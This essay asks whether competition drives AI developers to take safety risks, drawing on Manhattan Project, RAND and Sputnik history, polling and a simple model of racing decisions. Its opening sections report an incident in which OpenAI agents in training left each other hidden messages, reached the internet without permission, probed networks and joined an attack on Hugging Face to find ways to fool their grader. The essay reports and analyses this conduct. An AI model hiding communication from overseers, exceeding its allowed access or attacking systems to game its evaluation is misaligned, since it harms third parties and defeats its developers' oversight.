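The trouble had begun in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service that supplied them with software. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. Engineers repaired it and restarted the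 tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to leave messages and were back on the internet.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, later spent six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents, many of which had impossible exercises, hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the program that marked their work. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds but joined anyway, while a few refused.

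OpenAI adds in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had misunderstood the marking. Most already had the answer they needed, and the attack did not raise their scores. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

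Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI noticed odd activity on its own network on July 19, linked it to the break-in the next day and disclosed the link on July 21.

### Did competition contribute?

OpenAI lists cheating, stubborn persistence, unauthorised communication, agents that adopted each other's goals, missing safeguards and a slow response to early warnings, but it does not list competition. That omission is little evidence that competition played no part, because a company is unlikely to volunteer that it was hurrying to beat its rivals. The outside investigators can't settle the question either, because they had agreed to study what the agents did, not how OpenAI handled the incident or why its staff let the tests run.

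*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) gives the best evidence of haste. Months before the agents breached Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no new protections followed. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the employees were asking for similar monitoring, OpenAI's haste affected how early it could detect the attack.

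In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) takes the emails as proof that a greedy company raced ahead, and he wants its managers replaced. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report, says OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously. It also quotes Joshua Saxe, an outside security executive, who thinks OpenAI's security is about what you would expect of a fast-growing laboratory more intent on beating competitors than on strengthening its systems.

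But organisations without a serious rival also set dates and overrule people whose objections threaten them, as NASA did before Challenger, so pressure to meet a release date need not come from competition. And the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls on their own. That may well be right, but his argument is about incentives and isn't evidence of what happened at OpenAI that summer.

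A company with no rivals could have made several of the same mistakes. OpenAI thought the test environment was sealed, and nobody had seen so many agents organise an attack before. Researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, and that METR has documented dozens across the major companies. This record fits equally well with competition making everyone careless and with today's agents being hard for anyone to contain. Every company with such agents is in the race, so there is no developer outside it to compare them with.

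So haste probably contributed, at least by leaving the tests without monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere. Competition with rivals was a likely reason for the haste, but nobody has established that. Haste may also have affected training. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to fix every broken exercise. A developer with more time could have fixed more of them.

### What the simple story leaves out

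Competition does not always beat caution, since OpenAI did more after the attack than patch the hole and carry on. It paused part of the training of models it intended to release, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). eWeek reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". By that reasoning, these steps weakened OpenAI's competitive position.

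OpenAI's precautions came after a public scandal, while state attorneys general were asking questions, so they are weaker evidence of how the company acts without outside scrutiny. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with costly precautions but notes that after its first repair in July, it kept training the models that had learned to use the message board.

Earlier examples are better evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, though it was not sure the model needed them. That July, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download so it could run more safety tests, then released it in August. The two companies also tested each other's models that summer and published the results. These cases show that racing companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but not how much they would sacrifice, since the delay was short and the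 protections did not stop a release.

Safety can also win customers, because a bank or hospital doesn't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Anthropic's founders hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still defends that hope but concedes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Customers can reward only the safety they can see. They notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test that they wouldn't normally have heard of.

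That test was itself safety work. OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were so it could decide what protections they needed. A more reckless company might have skipped the test.

### Signs that urgency is becoming risk-taking

| Sign | A past example | What to check at an AI company | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date is fixed and tests get whatever time is left | Soyuz 1 before May Day | Testing time for each new model | Automated tests are faster |
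| Work carries on despite a known fault | Repairing the R-16 on its pad | How long work stops after an incident, and whether the company explains the cause | The fault was minor |
| Rules loosen as the danger they cover gets closer | NASA's repeated waivers for the shuttle's faulty seals | Policy changes shortly before a release | The old rule was badly written |
| Managers overrule or remove people who object | Engineers who opposed launching Challenger | Resignations, dismissals and leaked emails | An ordinary dispute |
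| The public learns of accidents late, or from the victims | Nedelin's "plane crash" | Who announced an incident, and how soon | The company was still investigating |

OpenAI shows several of these signs, though each is disputable. Before the Hugging Face attack, its agents had apparently used a German wiki as another message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers who found the pages think OpenAI learned of this and shut the agents down, but that the company seems not to have told the public. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who say it punished them for speaking up or for working with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from a single dismissal who is right, but repeated dismissals of people whose job is to object would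 be stronger evidence that the company punishes dissent.

Complaints from inside more than one company carry more weight because they are less likely to come from a single quarrel. In November, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relays a report by Axios. But safety researchers may always have been more worried than their managers, so it is useful to compare how many complained with how many did in earlier years.

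A developer can move fast without being reckless. DuPont's engineers hurried at Hanford and still left room for extra fuel, which cost money but saved the reactor. The AI equivalent would be a developer that runs more tests at once, pays for more outside testers and keeps the power to stop. OpenAI now expects its staff to halt the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Outsiders could ask how often staff have done this and how long each halt lasted. It would be worrying if they had never halted the work, since the company's agents have already escaped.

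## Creating wartime urgency without a war

The first scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb already knew that Hitler was dangerous. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were all émigrés of Jewish descent, and Wellerstein thinks this contributed a good deal to their fear of a Nazi bomb. AI researchers in the United States have a very different relationship with China. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 people from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than Americans did. Few of them had fled a war, and many still have family in China. A government that wants wartime urgency about AI would therefore need a source other than its researchers' personal histories.

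### The enemy the atomic scientists knew

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Warsaw two days before Germany invaded in 1939. His wife was too ill to travel and did not survive the war. In November 1939, he told James Chadwick, the physicist he worked for in Liverpool, that a bomb might be possible and that German scientists might be working on one. Chadwick gave him two assistants to investigate, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. American-born scientists were afraid too. Glenn Seaborg, who helped discover plutonium, told the Academy of Achievement that young people who call the bomb a mistake did not live through the time "when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler".

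Even so, people who shared the fear could disagree about which work was urgent. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, partly because he thought the Allies could lose the war for lack of radar. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) recounts that many of his colleagues at the radar laboratory thought it was crazy to move people to "this fool's project".

Secrecy then kept doubts from spreading. Samuel Goudsmit's mission found no German bomb, but nobody officially told the staff at Los Alamos, who worked it out gradually.

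### The same feeling at RAND

Daniel Ellsberg arrived at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1958, when the country was at peace. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he describes a place that felt much like the Manhattan Project. He worked seventy-hour weeks and read secret studies late into the night. The building's lights stayed on because people came and went at all hours, and at lunch the analysts talked only about work. Ellsberg and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg was earning as much as his father ever had, but he told his old Harvard adviser that he would gladly do the job for nothing.

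RAND's analysts believed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and that they themselves understood this danger better than the generals or the president. Ellsberg called the knowledge "an enlivening burden". Their belief came from secret estimates of a missile gap that did not exist. He later wrote that his security clearances had been his undoing, because the secret material kept him focused on an illusory threat instead of real ones.

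A country can produce this kind of urgency without a war. RAND did it with a few hundred clever people, an enemy they already feared, and information that outsiders could not check. Of these, AI companies have the clever people and some of the information that outsiders cannot check. Their staff also work very long hours on something they think could decide the future. But RAND's urgency was confined to a small group, and that group misunderstood the problem.

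### Why almost nobody stopped

In March 1944, by his own account, Rotblat heard General Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year Rotblat knew that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave. The security chief showed him a file containing accusations that he was a spy. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief let him go on condition that he told nobody why he was leaving, so the official reason was that he was worried about his wife.

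*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 memoir, lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral scruples and were happy to let others decide. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* attributes their staying largely to inertia.

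Robert Wilson, who ran a division at Los Alamos, recalls calling a meeting in early 1945 to ask why they were still building a bomb when Germany was nearly beaten. His account is in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982. About twenty people came, he remembers. Oppenheimer had warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with security, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. He argued that the United Nations was about to be founded, and that a peace designed without knowledge of the bomb would be a bad one. The group agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it. "I'd like to have stopped," Wilson said decades later, in a remark that Lamperti quotes. "I can't understand why I didn't."

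Oppenheimer had replaced one reason for hurrying with another, and the work continued at the same pace. According to CERN Courier, many of the scientists also had a new fear by 1944. They were more afraid of a postwar arms race than of a German bomb, yet they still hurried to build the weapon that would start that race.

In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though no less noble. Chadwick also wanted him back in Liverpool to revive its physics department. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of what he wrote. Still, the more important fact is that hundreds of others stayed.

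Pablo, a commenter on an online forum about the case, argues that Rotblat acted on information that everyone at Los Alamos had. Everyone there did know the course of the war, but the intelligence was less widely known, since Chadwick told Rotblat about it personally. Pablo argues more convincingly that people who have put years into a project are slow to accept that the reason for it has gone. Institutions are even slower. The United States learned in 1961 that the missile gap was imaginary, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

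### What Sputnik bought

Sputnik, the first satellite, is the usual example of a peacetime shock that benefited a country. Its launch in October 1957 surprised the American public but not President Eisenhower. CSIS's *Bad Idea* explains that American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of that year, and that the two countries' satellite programmes were about level. Eisenhower had chosen a slower rocket to keep the satellite separate from secret missile work. The CIA warned him that the first country to launch would gain prestige, but he disagreed. After the launch, *The New York Times* mentioned Sputnik in an average of eleven articles a day for the rest of October. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* concludes that the media largely created the crisis, although some people took it very seriously.

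Within a year the government had set up NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act. An education bill was already before Congress when Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee in charge, suggested that it might do better as a defence measure, according to the United States Senate's *Stewart E. McClure*. The Hechinger Report puts the act's cost at $887 million. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* paid for 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years, among other things.

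Federal spending on research and development rose from $4.4 billion in fiscal 1957 to $15.3 billion in 1964, according to the National Science Board's *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, budget authority versus obligations* (2018). The yearly figures suggest that Sputnik was not the only cause, though it often gets all the credit. Spending rose 45 per cent in 1959, the first full budget after the launch, but it had risen by the same percentage in fiscal 1956, which ended more than a year before the launch. The National Academies say that federal money for academic research grew fivefold between 1958 and 1968, and they attribute this to concern about cancer and heart disease as well as to Sputnik and the Cold War; a growing economy made the increase affordable.

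Federal R&D funding did not stay high either, falling from a peak of 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 per cent by 2022 (NCSES, *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D*, 2025).

Spending on Apollo was high despite limited public enthusiasm. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, reviewed decades of polls and found that most Americans in the 1960s did not think Apollo was worth the money. The one exception was July 1969, the month of the landing, when 53 per cent did. In the summer of 1965, a third of the country wanted to cut the space budget and 16 per cent wanted to raise it. Launius calls the political crisis that had brought support for the moon landing "fleeting".

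Apollo reached the moon even though the public lost interest, because Congress kept funding it. Sputnik seems to show that a scare gives a government a year or two to pass new measures, and that having a bill already written helps a great deal. The resulting agencies and laws can then outlast the public's alarm.

### A war against nature, and against carbon

In "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910), the philosopher William James argued that opponents of war misunderstood its appeal. He thought people valued the discipline, courage and sense of belonging they got from armies, and would not give up war until something else provided these. He proposed conscripting young men for several years of hard work in mines, on fishing boats and on building sites, as an army enlisted against nature. On this view, peacetime lacks shared hardship that people are proud of, which a society can create without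 an enemy.

Nobody has fully tried William James's proposal to conscript young people into civilian work as a "moral equivalent of war". Roosevelt's Civilian Conservation Corps, which put about three million young men to work in forests and parks from 1933, came fairly close, but they were volunteers who needed the wages during a depression. President Carter borrowed James's phrase for his energy programme in April 1977, asking for sacrifice when most people could still get petrol. Opponents pointed out that the initials spelled MEOW, and Congress took a year and a half to pass a much weaker law.

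Climate campaigners have made the most sustained attempt to use the wartime model. The writer Bill McKibben argued in 2016 that the world was already under attack from climate change and should build solar panels and wind turbines as America had built tanks and bombers. In 2013, Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf had found that wartime governments offered useful examples of how to raise money and move workers quickly. They also found severe limits, because those governments had set aside much of the normal democratic process. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff wrote in 2016 that he was encouraged by how fast the American economy had changed without much loss in living standards, but he doubted that anyone could reproduce the political consensus behind it.

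Americans did not agree on wartime mobilization until Pearl Harbor. In August 1941, with most of Europe under German rule, the House of Representatives voted by only 203 to 202 to keep conscripts in the army. Several national parliaments have declared a climate emergency since 2019, but none has rationed petrol or closed car factories. A declaration is unlikely to create wartime urgency when even a war in Europe barely did so in 1941.

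### DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment"

Within days of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated the same model as an arrival out of nowhere that had put China ahead. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared what officials and ordinary users in the two countries wrote about it over the following months. They found four different views of the Nvidia chips on which DeepSeek had trained:

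| | Officials | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls leak and need tightening | What does this do to Nvidia's share price? (Reddit) |
| China | The American blockade has failed | China still depends on Nvidia's software (Zhihu) |

The online users' reactions were fairly sensible. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek but noticed the dependence that Xinhua left out. Redditors had reason to think about share prices, since Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion in value in one day.

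American officials argued that R1 made it more urgent to build data centres faster, although the model seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, which could have been a reason to build fewer. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then point to these as proof of the race. The loop is plausible, and the missile gap worked in much the same way. But Liu and Widder go too far when they deny that the race is a fact the commentary describes. The race could be partly real even if talk of it is self-reinforcing. People who discuss chips on Reddit and Zhihu are also not a representative sample of the American or Chinese public.

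Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. The White House adviser David Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke it. As with the education bill in 1958, the shock mainly helped people who already knew what policies they wanted.

### Selling the race in Washington

AI companies have been warning Washington about a race with China for much longer. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

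Since then, companies have mostly used the race to argue against rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funds a group that has run ads on the same theme. OpenAI's submission to the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright law. Nvidia argues that America will win by selling Nvidia's chips abroad, while Anthropic argues that keeping them from China is how America will win. Because the race can be used equally well to support either policy, it does little to help anyone choose between them.

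Transformer has a stake in this argument too. It discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and has given money to researchers who helped shape the Biden administration's policy on China. It also accepts that some of those telling the story believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner probably does, and he has since started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and is said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

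### What the Genesis Mission got

The Genesis Mission suggests that presidential language is not enough to create urgency. Trump's order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the order itself brought no new money. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang (2025) also objects that Washington owned the bomb project, including its patents, but is now a customer of the companies that own the technology.

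In December 2025 the Energy Department announced about $320 million for the mission and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 problems to work on. A project on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost about $128 billion a year today, roughly 400 times the $320 million announced in December. Amazon alone had promised to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing facilities for government customers.

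Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, written at a Beijing think tank close to the Chinese government, adds that the same administration was cutting federal research funding. Li has an obvious interest in finding fault, but Congress and the president don't normally cut research during a national emergency. Both articles date from the mission's first weeks, which is too early to judge its scientific results. Despite the mission's grand name, its money and early deadlines look like those of a respectable research programme.

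### The public is worried, but about AI

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data reports that in a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

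People who fear China want America to develop AI faster, while people who fear AI want everyone to slow down. The two fears are easy to confuse because both make AI sound momentous. A politician who tries to make voters afraid of China by describing AI as powerful enough to decide the next century may well make them afraid of AI itself.

Many people hold both fears. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development, yet most also thought it important for their country to have the most advanced AI. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to out-compete China and so had more reason to hope for a different answer about rules.

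Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how race messages affected 2,000 Americans in 2018. Some read that the country should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, others read that an arms race would be dangerous, and a control group read neither message. On average, people weakly agreed both that America should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Those who read about the dangers supported cooperation clearly more than investment. The experiment did not ask about regulating companies, and it took place before most people had used a chatbot, so it is only a rough guide to how such messages affect voters now.

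People can also express concern in a poll without giving anything up. Launius notes that Americans have long liked the space programme but disliked paying for it. The AI polls show that a politician could find support for slowing AI development, but not how much those supporters would sacrifice for it. They also contain little evidence of public demand for speeding it up.

### What drives the people doing the work

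The rival that people inside AI companies fear is often another company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. The email, which came out in a lawsuit years later, suggests that Altman's private fear was of another California company. That fits awkwardly with what he told intelligence officials about China in 2017, though he may have believed both.

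Curiosity matters too, as it did at Los Alamos. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that he could give the usual arguments for doing the research, but that the truth was "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

These motives are very hard to separate from financial ones because both usually lead people to act the same way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. They said the board had endangered the company's mission, but they also stood to lose a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and loyalty would have led them to sign too.

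We learn more from people who had to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. His resignation is about the closest parallel in AI to Rotblat's, though unlike Rotblat he could say why he was leaving. A few other safety researchers have resigned publicly, but most of their colleagues have stayed.

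Not all of those who stay feel hurried by an enemy. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Roughly a third wanted slower progress, somewhat more than a third wanted faster progress, and the rest preferred the current pace. Most respondents did not work at the leading companies, where opinion may differ. But many researchers evidently want fast progress for its own sake and would still want it if China stopped competing.

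## Deciding whether to call for urgency, and against which danger

A leader who could create wartime urgency about AI would still have to decide whether to do so, and whether to direct it against China or against the dangers of AI itself. For the German bomb, it was enough to compare the harm of a sprint with the harm of losing. An AI sprint might fail to beat the rival, and it might also do no harm, so each side of the comparison needs a probability. Racing pays only if

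*a* × *V* > *d* × *K*

where:

- *a* is how much a sprint adds to the chance of finishing first.
- *V* is the value of finishing first instead of second.
- *d* is how much a sprint adds to the chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control.
- *K* is the cost of that catastrophe.

If the rival isn't racing, a country will finish first without hurrying. So *a* is *r* × *f*, where *r* is the chance that the rival is racing and *f* is how much hurrying would help if it is.

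To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose a catastrophe means losing 100 points and coming second means losing 40. A sprint raises the chance of beating a racing rival from 70 to 90 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 14 per cent. If the rival is racing, the sprint gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 points and loses 0.04 × 100 = 4, a net gain of 4. If the rival isn't racing, the sprint gains nothing and still loses 4. The sprint is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is more likely than not to be racing.

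If a government could first find out whether its rival was racing, it would sprint only against a rival that was. The last column shows the value of that knowledge in points, where one point is as valuable as lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point.

| Chance that the rival is racing | Net value of sprinting | Value of finding out first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.2 | 0.4 |
| 25% | −2 | 1 |
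| 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 75% | +2 | 1 |
| 90% | +3.2 | 0.4 |

Intelligence is worth most to a government that is undecided. At even odds, a spy service that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 1.2 points, while evidence as ambiguous as DeepSeek's release of R1 is worth only about 0.2.

A sprint can also provoke a rival that wasn't racing to start. Suppose an American sprint has an even chance of provoking a Chinese one that adds another 4 percentage points of risk. If China wasn't already racing, the American sprint then adds 6 points of risk on average instead of 4, so the government should be at least 60 per cent sure that China is racing before it sprints.

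If a sprint adds 9 percentage points of risk, it isn't worthwhile even against a rival that is certainly racing, so spying on the rival wouldn't change the decision, but learning how dangerous the sprint is might. A government might know its rival is racing but think a sprint is equally likely to add 1 point of risk or 15. The average added risk is then 8 points, which equals the sprint's benefit. Finding out which figure is right would be worth 3.5 points, more than any entry in the table, so testing AI systems is more urgent for that government than watching Beijing.

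### Where the camps differ

| Position | Value of finishing first | Danger that haste adds | Is China racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and win | Huge | Less than the danger of a Chinese win | Yes, or it soon will be |
| Keep the lead and slow down within it | Huge | Large at full speed, small with care | Yes, but it is behind |
| Stop, or slow down by treaty | Small if nobody can control the result | Large | Perhaps, but it might agree to stop |
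| Drop the race frame | Modest, as there is no finish line | Varies | Doubtful, or only because Americans say so |

The first two camps agree about the prize and mostly disagree about the danger. The second and third agree that the danger is serious but disagree about how long it would take to address, and so about whether the American lead is long enough.

The answer also depends on who is asking. Whether OpenAI beats Anthropic matters far more to OpenAI than to the American public. For Congress, *V* in a race between two American companies is close to zero, so almost any added danger is too much. Haste by those companies helps the country only to the extent that it also lengthens the American lead over China.

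### Race and win

Much of the current case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that China could compete once its leaders take AGI seriously. Another chapter, *The Project*, says that a lead of months could be decisive in a war.

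Aschenbrenner's best argument is about safety. He thinks the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution because each fears the other will win, and that a country with a healthy lead has room for error.

In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* described two scenarios. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and curbs the distillation of American models, so that by 2028 they are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it does neither, China is only a few months behind, and companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without prudent safety tests. Anthropic thinks the first is achievable because of the US lead in chips, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also thinks the winner's safety practices matter, since only 3 of 13 leading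 Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. Keeping chips from China improves the American chance of finishing first without making any American developer hurry, so it raises *a* and leaves *d* unchanged, unless Beijing responds by racing harder. All three measures would lengthen or entrench the American lead. But a lead protects nobody until its holder uses some of it for safety, and none of the measures specifies how much of it American developers should give up.

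President Trump made the case for racing in September, when he posted that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees and sees two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or publishing the open model that everyone else builds on. China leads in open models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months, and Leavy fears that inspections and release tests would keep American companies from catching up. That is a real drawback of such rules. But the two ways of winning conflict, because an American company that published the weights of the world's most powerful model would immediately give China access to it.

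### Keep the lead and slow down within it

Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, that democratic governments and companies limit the pace of progress together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and hack computers, so researchers can now study these dangers directly. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities.

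*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) sets out principles for a law, including compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

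He still considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks the race to the top works best when a careful company is in the lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how quickly AI could automate its own development. The model's estimates of how much time these measures would gain appear in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

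| Measure | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay before superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 5 months | Not given |
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days, probably a little too low | Not given |

A wait delays progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The delay is still modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two columns are not independent evidence, since both come from the same forecasting model, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement. Even so, both show delays far short of a year or two. At Gould and Bostock's ratio of about two days gained per day waited, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly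 six months. Amodei's initial waiting periods are too short for that, but his proposed law could achieve it because a government agency could lengthen them substantially.

The American lead over China is a tighter limit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and the extra year or two would not fit within it. Even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would only just cover the extra year or two. The plan therefore needs China to slow down as well, whether by agreement, for lack of chips, or because it learns by copying and has less to copy when the leader slows.

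OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

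Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, another way to express OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text. A perplexity of 5 means a model is as unsure of the next piece of text, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Perplexity leaves out whatever a model learns in later stages of training, so a developer could stay under a limit and still make its agents more dangerous. The proposal also commits OpenAI to very little because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

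Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has a more basic objection to any plan of this kind. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a version that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together at the critical point, make one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before careless companies catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts in practice to the open jingoism of people who want America to win, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys should accelerate. He prefers methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, such as honest argument. Racing doesn't meet that test, since a careless company or the Chinese government could follow the same reasoning.

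### What safety rules would cost

Alexander has also estimated how much of its lead over China the United States would lose by regulating AI for safety. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) considers laws requiring large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for catastrophic abilities. He assumes the tests would cost $25 million, at most 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more needed to train one very large model. People at AI companies told him that the true figure, including staff and delay, was nearer 1 per cent, and he adds another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. If America has 10 times China's computing power, a 2 per cent loss would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

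The division is correct, since 10/1.02 is 9.8, but the loss is easier to judge in days. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If every doubling of computing power buys the same amount of time, the rules cost

log(1.02) / log(10) = 0.0086

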